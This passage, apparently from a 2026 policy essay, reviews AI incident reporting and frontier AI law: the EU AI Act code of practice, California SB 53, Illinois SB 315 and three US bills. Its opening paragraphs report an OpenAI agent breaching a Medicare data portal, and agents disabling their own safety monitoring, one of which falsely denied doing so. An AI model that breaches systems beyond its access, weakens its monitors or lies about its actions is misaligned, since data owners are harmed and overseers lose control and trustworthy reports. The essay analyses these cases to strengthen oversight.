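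The delay was more serious in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a minor breach needs prompt notice, because the portal's owner cannot close the gap or check for other damage until it knows about the breach.

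In two later cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought the behaviour might be "benign" persistence with a task but could not satisfactorily explain the cause. A safety engineer would not need to know the cause before acting, because the hazard is that an agent can change its own monitoring, whatever its motive. The company can remove that access and keep records that the agent cannot edit, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's account.

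Since the summer, OpenAI has begun rewriting its safety framework, after an incident involving one of its model evaluations and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. This substantial expense is better evidence of commitment than a promise.

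In November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would place assessors inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An auditor should look at how the first serious dispute ends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, covers incident response and controls during research, internal use and public release, but has no separate stage for retirement.

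Governments are not well prepared to fill the gaps in reporting. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, whose safety chapter covers many of the questions in the opening table. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, signatories must:

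- set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed
- assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company
- give a board committee or another independent body the job of oversight
- report to the EU's AI Office on each model's safety, and update the report if its reasoning no longer holds
- keep records for at least ten years.

The developer still chooses the thresholds and makes the decision, but it has to justify both to a regulator.

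California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe their thresholds and safeguards, and how they review these before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law also protects staff who report serious dangers. Developers must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and send monthly updates on the investigation.

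A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to "consider" a pause is harder to fine than one that promises to pause, so the law may discourage the precise commitments that make a framework useful.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The Medicare breach was far below these thresholds. A framework limited to catastrophic risks could therefore leave out many of the smaller incidents that are warning signs of larger ones.

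Illinois's SB 315 would require a yearly audit by a competent, independent third party. The auditor would check compliance with the law, whereas Anthropic's own yearly review checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

### Who would accept the risk under the US bills

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

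| Proposal | Who would decide whether a model's risk is acceptable |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, without binding federal safety standards, unless the regulator blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | The government, which would have to approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer, with government evaluators inside the company and a regulator that could block the model or limit how fast capabilities grow |

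The MONITOR Act is closest to the military rule on accepting risk. But its approval applies to release, and several of the problems described here arose earlier, while companies were using or testing models internally. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators could see that internal work as it happened. Developers would also be liable for harm their models unintentionally caused to third parties, which would give them a financial reason to look for hazards that evaluators hadn't asked about. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic went from "may imminently meet" its own threshold to having met it in about a week.
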